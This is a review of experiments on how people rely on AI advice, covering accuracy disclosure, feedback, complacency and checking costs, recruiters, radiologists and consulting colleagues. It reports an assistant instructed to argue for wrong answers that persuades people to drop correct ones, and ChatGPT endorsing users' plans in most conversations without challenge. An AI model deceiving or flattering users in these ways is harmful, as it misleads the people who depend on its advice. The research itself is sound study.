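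*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of how people respond when told that an AI is inaccurate. The researchers gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants picked the honest contestant in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's pick and could switch to it. The researchers used stored GPT-4 answers to build advisers that were right in one, two or three of the five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%). Half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding.

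When people weren't told the AI's accuracy, they switched in 22%, 24% and 25% of transcripts with advisers that were 20%, 40% and 60% accurate, a difference well within chance. When they were told, they switched in 14%, 17% and 23%. The 20% adviser lowered people's accuracy by 5 percentage points from their first answers when its accuracy was undisclosed, but did not lower it when disclosed. The 60% adviser raised accuracy by about 10 points in both cases.

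Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's expectations. Participants typically guessed that the AI would be right in three of the five transcripts, so disclosure gave them new information only about the two worse advisers. But the evidence that disclosure restored people's performance is weaker than it looks. The two groups with the 20% adviser finished at almost the same accuracy, 26% without disclosure and 25% with it. The benefit appears only in the change from first to final answers, because the informed group happened to start lower.

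People who were told the AI's accuracy also relied much too little on the best adviser. They were right about 37% of the time by themselves, so always following its advice would have raised their accuracy by 23 points, but they gained only about 10. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses and therefore saw an adviser that was right 60% of the time as no better than themselves, which limited how much knowing its accuracy could help them.

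### Watching the AI succeed and fail

Earlier experiments found that people rely more on systems they have seen perform better. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time, and found that people moved more towards the answers of the more accurate ones. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with AI advice. They trusted the more accurate model more, and their self-reported trust in it rose over the 20 cases.

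Yin and colleagues also varied the accuracy that people saw, in an experiment with 1,042 participants. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 predictions, then gave everyone the same predictions for the last 20. People who had seen it do better switched to its answers more often, whether they had read that it was 50% or 90% accurate.

In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the feedback, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think people mainly compared the model with themselves. Only 3.4% of participants had matched its score, so nearly everyone learned that the model had done better than they had. The exception was people who had read 90% and then saw 55%. They did not follow the model more, even when they had scored lower than it did.

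Unlike these models, a chatbot can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people can judge an assistant's accuracy in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser had hidden instructions on which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave in.

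In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which each student had felt very unsure about, 95% adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so students still relied on the assistant to some extent after four straight errors.

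The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The shares of students who adopted the assistant's answer were 90%, 88% and 89%, so its accuracy record made little or no difference. Reliance stayed high from the first conversation, which suggests that people follow a chatbot until something shows them its mistakes.

Because comparing separate experiments is risky, the third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by making the fifth question the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with it, and others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer. The table shows how many abandoned their correct answer.

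| | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant with the better record far more, both in conversations and with hints. Without feedback, the differences could have been due to chance. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive overall, but did not clearly help people tell whether it was reliable. Learning to rely on a good adviser also had a downside. Of the people whose assistant had been right four times out of four, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

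The fourth experiment, which included feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers in an online sample of American adults. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which are too close to distinguish. These advisers were other participants who had to defend an assigned answer, and in 48% of conversations they were arguing against their own answer. Even when they defended a true answer, they made false statements 35% of the time. They were therefore very different from the knowledgeable colleague a professional might consult.

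In all four experiments, the assistant's errors came from instructions to argue for a wrong answer, participants received no payment for accuracy, and each person had only five conversations. The differences between 100%, 50% and 0% accuracy are also much larger than the difference between 80% and 95%.

### The shape of the curve

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The researchers then drew a random price, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so they had no reason to misstate what the tool was worth to them.

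A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would bid about $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, a drop of 6 cents between one error and five, compared with the 20 cents expected.

Participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well. This could explain why bids were low, but not why they changed so little with the number of errors. If people had reduced every chance of success by the same proportion, the bid of $0.27 after one error would imply a bid of $0.15 after five.

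The next table shows these bids alongside results from the other experiments that tested at least three levels of accuracy, in each experiment's own measure of reliance.

| Experiment | What people knew about accuracy | AI's accuracy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Nothing | 20%, 40%, 60% | 22%, 24%, 25% switched |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | The exact figure | 20%, 40%, 60% | 14%, 17%, 23% switched |
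| Jones and colleagues, second experiment | Nothing | 0%, 50%, 100% | 89%, 88%, 90% adopted its answer |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | The result of each conversation | 0%, 50%, 100% | 61%, 80%, 95% adopted its answer |
| Anthis and colleagues | Ten results | 50%, 70%, 90% | bids of $0.21, $0.24, $0.27 |

When people get no information about the AI's accuracy, their reliance does not change with it. When they do get information, reliance rises with accuracy, but too gradually. People who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones would do best to never follow the AI when it is less accurate than they are and always follow it when it is more accurate. The participants in these experiments instead relied too much on poor advisers and, in the game-show and diagram experiments, too little on good ones.

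### What slows learning

Outside the laboratory, few people get the prompt and authoritative feedback that Jones and colleagues gave. A doctor who sends a patient home may not learn for months whether that was right, or may never learn if the patient goes elsewhere. Research that Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) review in *Does More Advice Help?* shows that without such feedback, people rely on other cues, including how often the AI agrees with them.

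*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, a 2018 paper on human advisers, gives the conditions under which agreement is a useful cue. If two judges with accuracies p and a make independent errors on yes/no questions, they agree at the rate pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). The person in the example agrees 62% of the time with the AI that is 80% accurate and will agree 68% of the time with the one that is 95% accurate, so a 15-point gain in accuracy raises agreement by only 6 points.

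Small differences take many cases to notice. By a conventional statistical test, a person would need about 500 cases to distinguish 62% agreement from 68% with reasonable confidence, but only about 40 to distinguish 80% accuracy from 95% if they got feedback on every case.

Agreement rises with the AI's accuracy at a rate of 2p − 1, where p is the person's own accuracy, so agreement is more informative for people who are good at the task. For someone who is right 90% of the time, an improvement in the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95% raises agreement from 74% to 86%. For someone who is right half the time, agreement stays at 50% however accurate the AI becomes. Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in this position. Half of the answers that people took into the first four conversations were wrong, and the assistant agreed with exactly half of them. Without feedback, good advice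 is therefore hardest to recognise for the people who would gain most from it. Agreement is also misleading when the AI makes the same mistakes as the person, because each shared error looks like confirmation.

People can be slow to revise their first impression of an AI, even when it starts making mistakes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people used an accurate assistant to answer questions about videos. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Most people accepted those answers, and accuracy fell to about 20% on questions about parts of the video they had not watched. In the third of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants resisted false claims without feedback, since the assistant persuaded them less often when it argued for a wrong answer (48%) than for a right one (81%). Yet in the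 last conversation they relied on it as much as others did. They knew enough to reject some wrong answers, but apparently not enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

People can also fail to notice when an AI improves. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that on tasks with a correct answer, people who corrected a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. The effect disappeared when the corrections concerned matters of opinion. Correcting a system probably draws attention to its errors, so asking users to report mistakes may lower their reliance on it even as it improves.

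Another obstacle is that an AI's mistakes are often confined to certain kinds of case, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. Suppose the 95% AI makes all five of its errors on one kind of case that comes up 10 times in 100. It is right on half of those cases and on all of the others. A person who is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, and who knows the pattern, can decide those 10 alone, follow the AI on the other 90 and get 97 right. But to learn the pattern, they have only 10 informative cases in every 100, and they have to notice what these have in common.

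Anthis and colleagues tested whether the location of errors matters by placing them on either simple or complex diagrams. They expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a person would find those diagrams easy. The average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants responded to the number of errors but not detectably to their location, although ten examples gave them little chance to learn a pattern.

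### Information about the case at hand

If overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single recommendation, showing people more about that recommendation might help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All saw an AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical specifications, and some saw written explanations. The aim was for people to accept the verdict when the two separate conclusions agreed and look harder when they conflicted.

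Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of decisions with the bare verdict to 66.9% with the separate verdicts and explanations. People followed right advice more often (77.4% of cases, up from 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Overall, they followed the AI about 9 percentage points more. If they had done so equally for right and wrong advice, their accuracy would have risen by about 4.7 points, nearly all of the 5.1 points they gained. Always following the AI would have brought their accuracy to 75%.

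The separate verdicts increased reliance when they agreed and made no difference when they conflicted. People took agreement as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. In another experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not change. More detail about a recommendation can therefore lead people to accept it, which improves decisions only when they were following the AI too little.

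Detail in an AI's advice helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones if it differs between the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) varied how well an AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People working alone were right about 55% of the time. With four versions of the AI that were each right 66% of the time, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78% as the stated confidence became more informative. People also reached 78% with a fifth version that was right only 55% of the time, which they could hardly have done without some indication of when to ignore it. Each version had only 21 to 23 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

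## Why do people check less as the AI gets better?

You can't tell how carefully someone checked a recommendation just from whether they followed it. One radiologist may accept the AI's verdict after studying the image for a minute, and another after a glance. Researchers therefore measure checking by the number of failures people catch, the time they spend on each case, or the amount of information they open before deciding.

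### Monitoring a system that rarely fails

Much of the evidence comes from flight simulations, because pilots monitor automated systems while doing other work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer a target with a joystick and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

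For some participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. From the second block on, the constant group caught significantly fewer of the routine's failures than the alternating group. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of them, while the constant group stayed at a low level. The constant group improved when the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, but still did not catch up.

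The researchers had predicted this because they thought people form an impression of a device when they first use it, and that the impression hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. They were surprised that the level of reliability made no detectable difference. Participants whose routine missed 7 malfunctions per block did no better than those whose routine missed 2. The subgroups were so small that the experiment could have overlooked a moderate difference. Still, its main result is about whether the routine's reliability stayed constant, so it does not show that people check less as accuracy rises.

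*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The disadvantage of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability, so complacency in these experiments depended on having other work that competed for attention.

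Later studies did find that the level of reliability matters. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies with a similar set-up, in which people trusted the system more and monitored it worse as its reliability rose. Monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability, and it got worse as people gained experience with the system. It was also worse when the displays were mentally demanding to read.

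Whether trust causes the decline is less clear. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it worse. But *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* compared automation that was 50% and 90% reliable, and found that people monitored the more reliable system worse but that trust had little effect.

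People may also find it harder to notice a decline in a more reliable system. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* re-analysed a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. When the loss was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90%, even though a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, compared with a fifth for a fall from 75% to 70%. They may have been responding to the total number of errors, which was still lower with the better aid.

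Other experiments varied how much of a task the automation does, rather than how often it is right. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. As the automation did more, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed and they had to take over. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found the decline. The decline was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, for example from highlighting part of a scan to recommending a recall. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones.

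### What a check is worth

People may check less because checking a better system gains them less. Let e be the AI's error rate, k the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check in time and effort. Then

value of a check = e × k × L − c

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $100. A check prevents an average loss of $15 when the AI is right 75% of the time, but only $0.60 when it is right 99% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 8.3% (5/60).

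| AI's accuracy | Gain from a check, before its cost | Does a check costing 5 pay? | Errors that get through per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | Yes | 10 |
| 85% | 9 | Yes | 6 |
| 91% | 5.4 | Yes | 3.6 |
| 93% | 4.2 | No | 7 |
| 99% | 0.6 | No | 1 |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 91% to 93%, the person stops checking and nearly twice as many errors get through. The AI has to reach 96.4% accuracy before its unchecked work has as few errors as the checked work of the 91% version.

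Stopping checks is still sensible for a person who bears all the losses. Over 100 cases, they lose 860 with the 91% AI (360 from errors and 500 from checking) and 700 with the 93% AI. But if a radiologist stops checking, the patient bears the errors, saves nothing on checking and faces almost twice the risk. And if the person checking feels only a tenth of the loss from an error, each check on the 75% AI gains them 1.5, less than the 5 it takes, so they skip it and 25 errors get through instead of 10. Having to answer for the decision raises the person's share of the loss, and expecting a colleague to check as well lowers the gain from their own check.

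Checking can also be worthwhile when errors are rare but serious. If an uncaught error causes a loss of 10,000, checking the 99% accurate AI gains 60 on average. Whether to check therefore depends on the size of the loss as well as the AI's accuracy.

The model explains why people with nothing else to do watched the gauges well at any reliability, since they gave up almost nothing by checking. It doesn't explain the effect of steady reliability. Checking was much more useful when the routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions than when it missed 2, yet participants did not catch a detectably larger share of the misses. Habits and first impressions seem to matter as well as the effort and benefit of checking.

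### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model on similar reasoning and tested it on professional recruiters. In the model, an AI gives a recruiter a signal about a candidate, and the recruiter makes the effort to find out the truth only if the signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates and misses some errors. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everyone, or with a perfect AI, but makes some with any AI in between.

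This result assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If a check only improves the recruiter's judgment, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges, accuracy is lower with a useless AI than with a perfect one, though it can still fall at some points as the AI improves.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the candidates' actual ability because the applications were built from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills. Recruiters had to click on sections of each application to see them.

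Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters one of three AI systems or none. Two were real algorithms that were right about 75% and 85% of the time. The third gave the correct answer. Recruiters with an AI read how accurate it was, and for the third system the stated figure was more than 99%. Everyone assessed 4 applications alone and then 8 with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each whether they had decided correctly. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

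For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score out of 10 takes confidence into account, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
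| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI, but the evidence is thin. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.5), and the gap in the confidence-based score is borderline significant (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nonetheless calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, says that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than recruiters with none. The 85% group actually did slightly better than the group without AI, though that difference could also be due to chance.

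The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than the other groups, and about 50% longer than recruiters without AI. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those without AI. So the weaker AI seems to have made people look longer than usual, rather than the better AI making them less attentive. It's unclear what recruiters with the weaker AI did with the extra time, since they clicked on about the same amount of information.

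A recruiter who had stopped checking and accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time. The actual recruiters were right 74% of the time, so they must have overruled at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100. With the near-perfect AI, they overruled about 15% of its recommendations and were about 15 points less accurate than it was. Collins concludes that in simple prediction tasks like this one, employers should remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them attentive.

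Much of the pattern comes from experienced recruiters. With the near-perfect AI, they were right 11 percentage points more often than experienced recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 17 points. With the 75%-accurate AI, experienced recruiters gained 3 points and less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is almost always right.

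The table shows that recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI in only 53% of cases. This is puzzling, because if they had ignored it and their errors had been independent of its errors, they would still have matched it in about 61% of cases by coincidence. Either their judgments differed from the AI's more than independence would predict, or "following" measured something other than making the same decision, and the paper does not establish which.

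Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the numbers, and expects a replication to reproduce the differences in time and effort more readily than the difference in accuracy. If the wording was the cause, an employer could keep recruiters alert by describing a good AI more cautiously.

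The recruiters' results also expose a gap in the simple formula, which assumes that a check can only help. Let w be the chance that a check leads the person to overturn a right recommendation. Then

value of a check = L × [e × k − (1 − e) × w] − c

Suppose a check overturns only 2% of right answers (w = 2%). Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, checking then adds 13.5 right answers per 100 with the 75% AI and loses 1.4 per 100 with the 99% AI. Once the AI is right more than about 97% of the time, checking does more harm than good on average, even if it takes no effort. The recruiters with the near-perfect AI overturned about 15% of right recommendations, far more than 2%. So less checking can be an improvement, provided that people drop the checks that mostly overturn right answers.

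The HBS AI Institute suggests displaying the AI's confidence, signalling uncertainty on borderline cases, and asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. The experiment did not test any of these measures, and the institute does not take the results as a reason to deploy worse AI.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

In the calculations so far, the chance of catching an error stays at 60%. In practice, that chance probably falls as errors become rarer, because people who expect few errors need stronger evidence before they call something an error.

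Breast screening offers some evidence about rare targets. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer. Three study radiologists, who did not know how many cancers there were, recalled 81% of these women when they read the same images in the half-cancer set.

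The study radiologists also recalled many more healthy women. They correctly cleared 67%, while the original radiologists had cleared 98%. On d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, the original radiologists scored about 2.4 and the study radiologists about 1.3. The study radiologists found more cancers because they were more willing to recall women, not because they were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The comparison is rough, since the original radiologists were different people who also had information about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

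If the same thing happens when people look for an AI's mistakes, improvement makes checking less valuable in two ways, because there are fewer errors to find and people catch a smaller share of them. A check on the 99% accurate AI gains 0.6 before its cost if the person has a 60% chance of catching an error, but 0.3 if the chance is 30%. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. If an AI improves by getting the easy cases right first, its last mistakes will be on cases that confuse people too. The recruiters' instructions mentioned that the AI's mistakes had been on close calls.

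The flight simulations offer some evidence against the effect of rarity. Participants who had 7 failures to find in each block did not find a detectably larger share than those who had 2. But even 2 failures in a 10-minute block are frequent compared with the errors of a system that is right 99% of the time.

Six weeks after the first reading, the study radiologists read the same mammograms again with an AI's marks and scores. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, although having seen the images before may have helped them read faster. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women, and their d′, which measures how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases, rose from 1.3 to about 1.8.

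Half of the women in this sample had cancer, so missed cancers count for far more than they would in ordinary screening. Most women in a real screening programme are healthy, so the fall in false alarms would affect many more people than the extra missed cancers. But a missed cancer is much more serious than a false alarm, and it harms the woman, not the radiologist who saves time by checking less.

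### Loss of skill

People may also become worse at checking if they seldom work without the AI. A recruiter who accepts its recommendations for years gets little practice judging applications, and could be less likely to catch an error even when they do check. Dell'Acqua mentions this risk, but the experiment lasted only an hour, too short to test it. Accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the 32 scored applications.

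Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used chess to test what happens immediately after people receive an answer. They recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles. In some games an AI showed them the best move at critical moments. In others it only flagged those moments as important, and in others the players had no help.

Players who saw the best move played it, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the next moves. The researchers attribute this to players losing their train of thought and putting in less effort. The recommended move may also have led to positions that the players would not have chosen and did not understand. Neither explanation involves losing skill, because the decline appeared within a single game. Players still did better overall when shown the best move than when given no help.

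To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to test how well people work without the AI, both before they start using it and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Without the comparison group, they couldn't rule out that a decline came from harder cases, a heavier workload or a change in who does the work.

Flagging critical moments without showing the answer may keep people thinking. In the chess games, flags improved the immediate move less than showing the best move did, but players also played better on the moves that followed. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from the flag alone, while weaker players got less and often needed the answer. Flagging works only if the AI can tell which moments are critical, which is easier in chess than in reviewing job applications. Flagging also takes time, so Poulidis and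 colleagues recommend direct instructions when speed matters most, as when two aircraft are about to collide.

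## Why do people want to talk to other people before acting on AI advice?

People can check an AI's recommendation by looking at the case again or by talking to someone about it, which usually takes longer. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), 60 people answered 42 two-choice medical questions, then went through them a second time. The second pass took a median of 11 minutes for people who reconsidered alone and 51 minutes for those who discussed the questions by text chat in groups of three. Discussion therefore took about two extra hours of each group's combined time.

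People who talk to someone before acting on AI advice may want facts that the AI lacks, a check from someone who makes different mistakes, reasons they can question, someone to share the responsibility, or a way to justify the decision later. Most conversations provide several of these at once. To tell the motives apart, a researcher has to change something that matters to only one of them and see whether people still want to talk.

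### Facts the AI lacks

A child protection worker may know that a grandmother has just moved in with a family, while the software that scored the family's risk has only last year's records. If the score is surprising, it makes sense to ask a colleague who has visited the home.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with its own AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. One interviewee said they now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial and still went to colleagues for it. A third said Claude lacked their knowledge of how their team's code worked. The interviewees worked for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously, so they had reason to exaggerate how far it could replace colleagues. They were using the models of August 2025, and newer ones may work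 well with less knowledge from colleagues.

If people talked to others mainly to get facts the AI lacked, they should want to talk less when the AI has those facts. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing tasks for a presentation due that day, with or without AI, and to rate how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. In some scenarios the AI was a general chatbot, and in others it could also read the company's documents, past projects and team messages. This access changed the ratings by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

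Participants wanted something other than facts, or they thought the important facts weren't in any document. One participant gave both reasons, saying that a colleague who had worked on the same project adds "a nuanced context and some peer validation".

The kind of task made more difference. Using AI lowered the wish to consult a colleague by 0.24 points on average, but the size of the drop varied.

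| Task | What the worker wants | Drop in the wish to consult a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | New ideas | 0.41 |
| Proofing | Feedback on the work | 0.26 |
| Assurance | Confirmation that their view is sound | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Search | Information | 0.12 (could be chance) |

AI is a good substitute for a colleague when someone needs to look something up, but participants were less inclined to consult colleagues about searches than about anything else, so AI had less room to reduce that inclination. They were most inclined to consult colleagues for assurance, and AI reduced this inclination only slightly, if at all. Participants rated imagined situations, and people may behave differently when a real colleague is busy.

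### A check from someone who makes different mistakes

In the earlier example, the person, who is right 70% of the time, disagrees with the 80% accurate AI in 38 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them. The person asks a colleague who is also right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the person's and the AI's. The colleague sides with the person in 17 of the 38 cases. The AI is wrong in about 10 of those 17, so the colleague's support is a reason, though a weak one, to overrule it.

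If the AI is right in 95 cases, the colleague sides with the person against it in 11 cases, and the AI is wrong in only 2 or 3 of those 11, so the colleague's opinion should no longer change the decision. That opinion is also worth less if the colleague has the same training and blind spots as the person. Consistent with this, the study of medical questions found that groups gain more from discussion when their members differ in what they know and how sure they are.

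In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, 336 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some could click a button to get a second opinion, which was another person's judgment. When these peers usually agreed with the AI, people who used the button at least once asked for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. When the peers usually disagreed with the AI, the figures were 43% and 37%.

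The differences fit the idea that people want to check suspicious advice, but they were small and could be due to chance. The median participant finished in about three minutes, too little time to read 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each, so many participants probably had only a vague idea of when to doubt the AI.

If people want only a check on the AI's advice, a second AI that makes different mistakes should satisfy them as well as a person would. Lu and colleagues tested part of this with 516 people, most of whom saw a second opinion on every review. Some were told that it came from a person and others that it came from another AI. This made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the first AI. The result suggests that people use a second opinion in the same way whatever its source, but it does not show that they would be equally keen to ask for one.

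### Reasons one can question

Talking to another person lets people ask why, raise an objection and judge whether the answer is sound, which they can't do with a recommendation that comes without reasons.

People seem to value this even when they end up disagreeing. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for their children. A questionnaire about each person's values determined what three AI advisers would say. The first used the person's values to argue for the decision those values favoured. The second recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared about less, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision.

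Participants chose the third adviser in 40% of cases, about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched them in both respects and 10 points more often than the one that shared only their decision. They may have wanted a challenge based on things they cared about, rather than confirmation. But all three advisers were AIs, so the result doesn't explain why anyone would want this from a person.

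Chatbots can give many reasons, so researchers can test whether people need a human to provide them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

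ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. It gave reasons for its recommendations far more often, so people who want reasons can get more of them from a chatbot. People also rated it as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing. It endorsed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. ChatGPT never challenged a plan outright, and the human advisers did so in 3% of conversations.

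The conversations had no detectable effect on behaviour. On average, people planned to give £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but these differences could be due to chance. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. A trusted colleague might know more about the subject and be more easily recognised as human.

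### Sharing responsibility and regret

Someone who decides with others bears less responsibility if the decision goes badly, but still has some say in it. Parents deciding whether to end a baby's life support may want to share that responsibility without giving up the choice altogether. Unlike the motives discussed so far, this one can apply even if the conversation does not improve the decision.

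In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) tested whether bad outcomes make people want to decide with others. They ran an online gambling task with 125 people, then repeated it with 496. In each of 48 rounds, participants first chose whether to play alone or in a group of five. They then saw two lotteries, each with two possible results, ranging from a gain of 200 to a loss of 200. Participants playing alone picked a lottery themselves, while those in a group cast one of five votes and the majority decided.

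Participants then saw the results of both lotteries. El Zein and Bahrami measured how bad a round was by subtracting the rejected lottery's result from the chosen one's. For example, losing 50 when the other lottery would have paid 200 counts as −250, which combines the loss with the regret of missing a better result.

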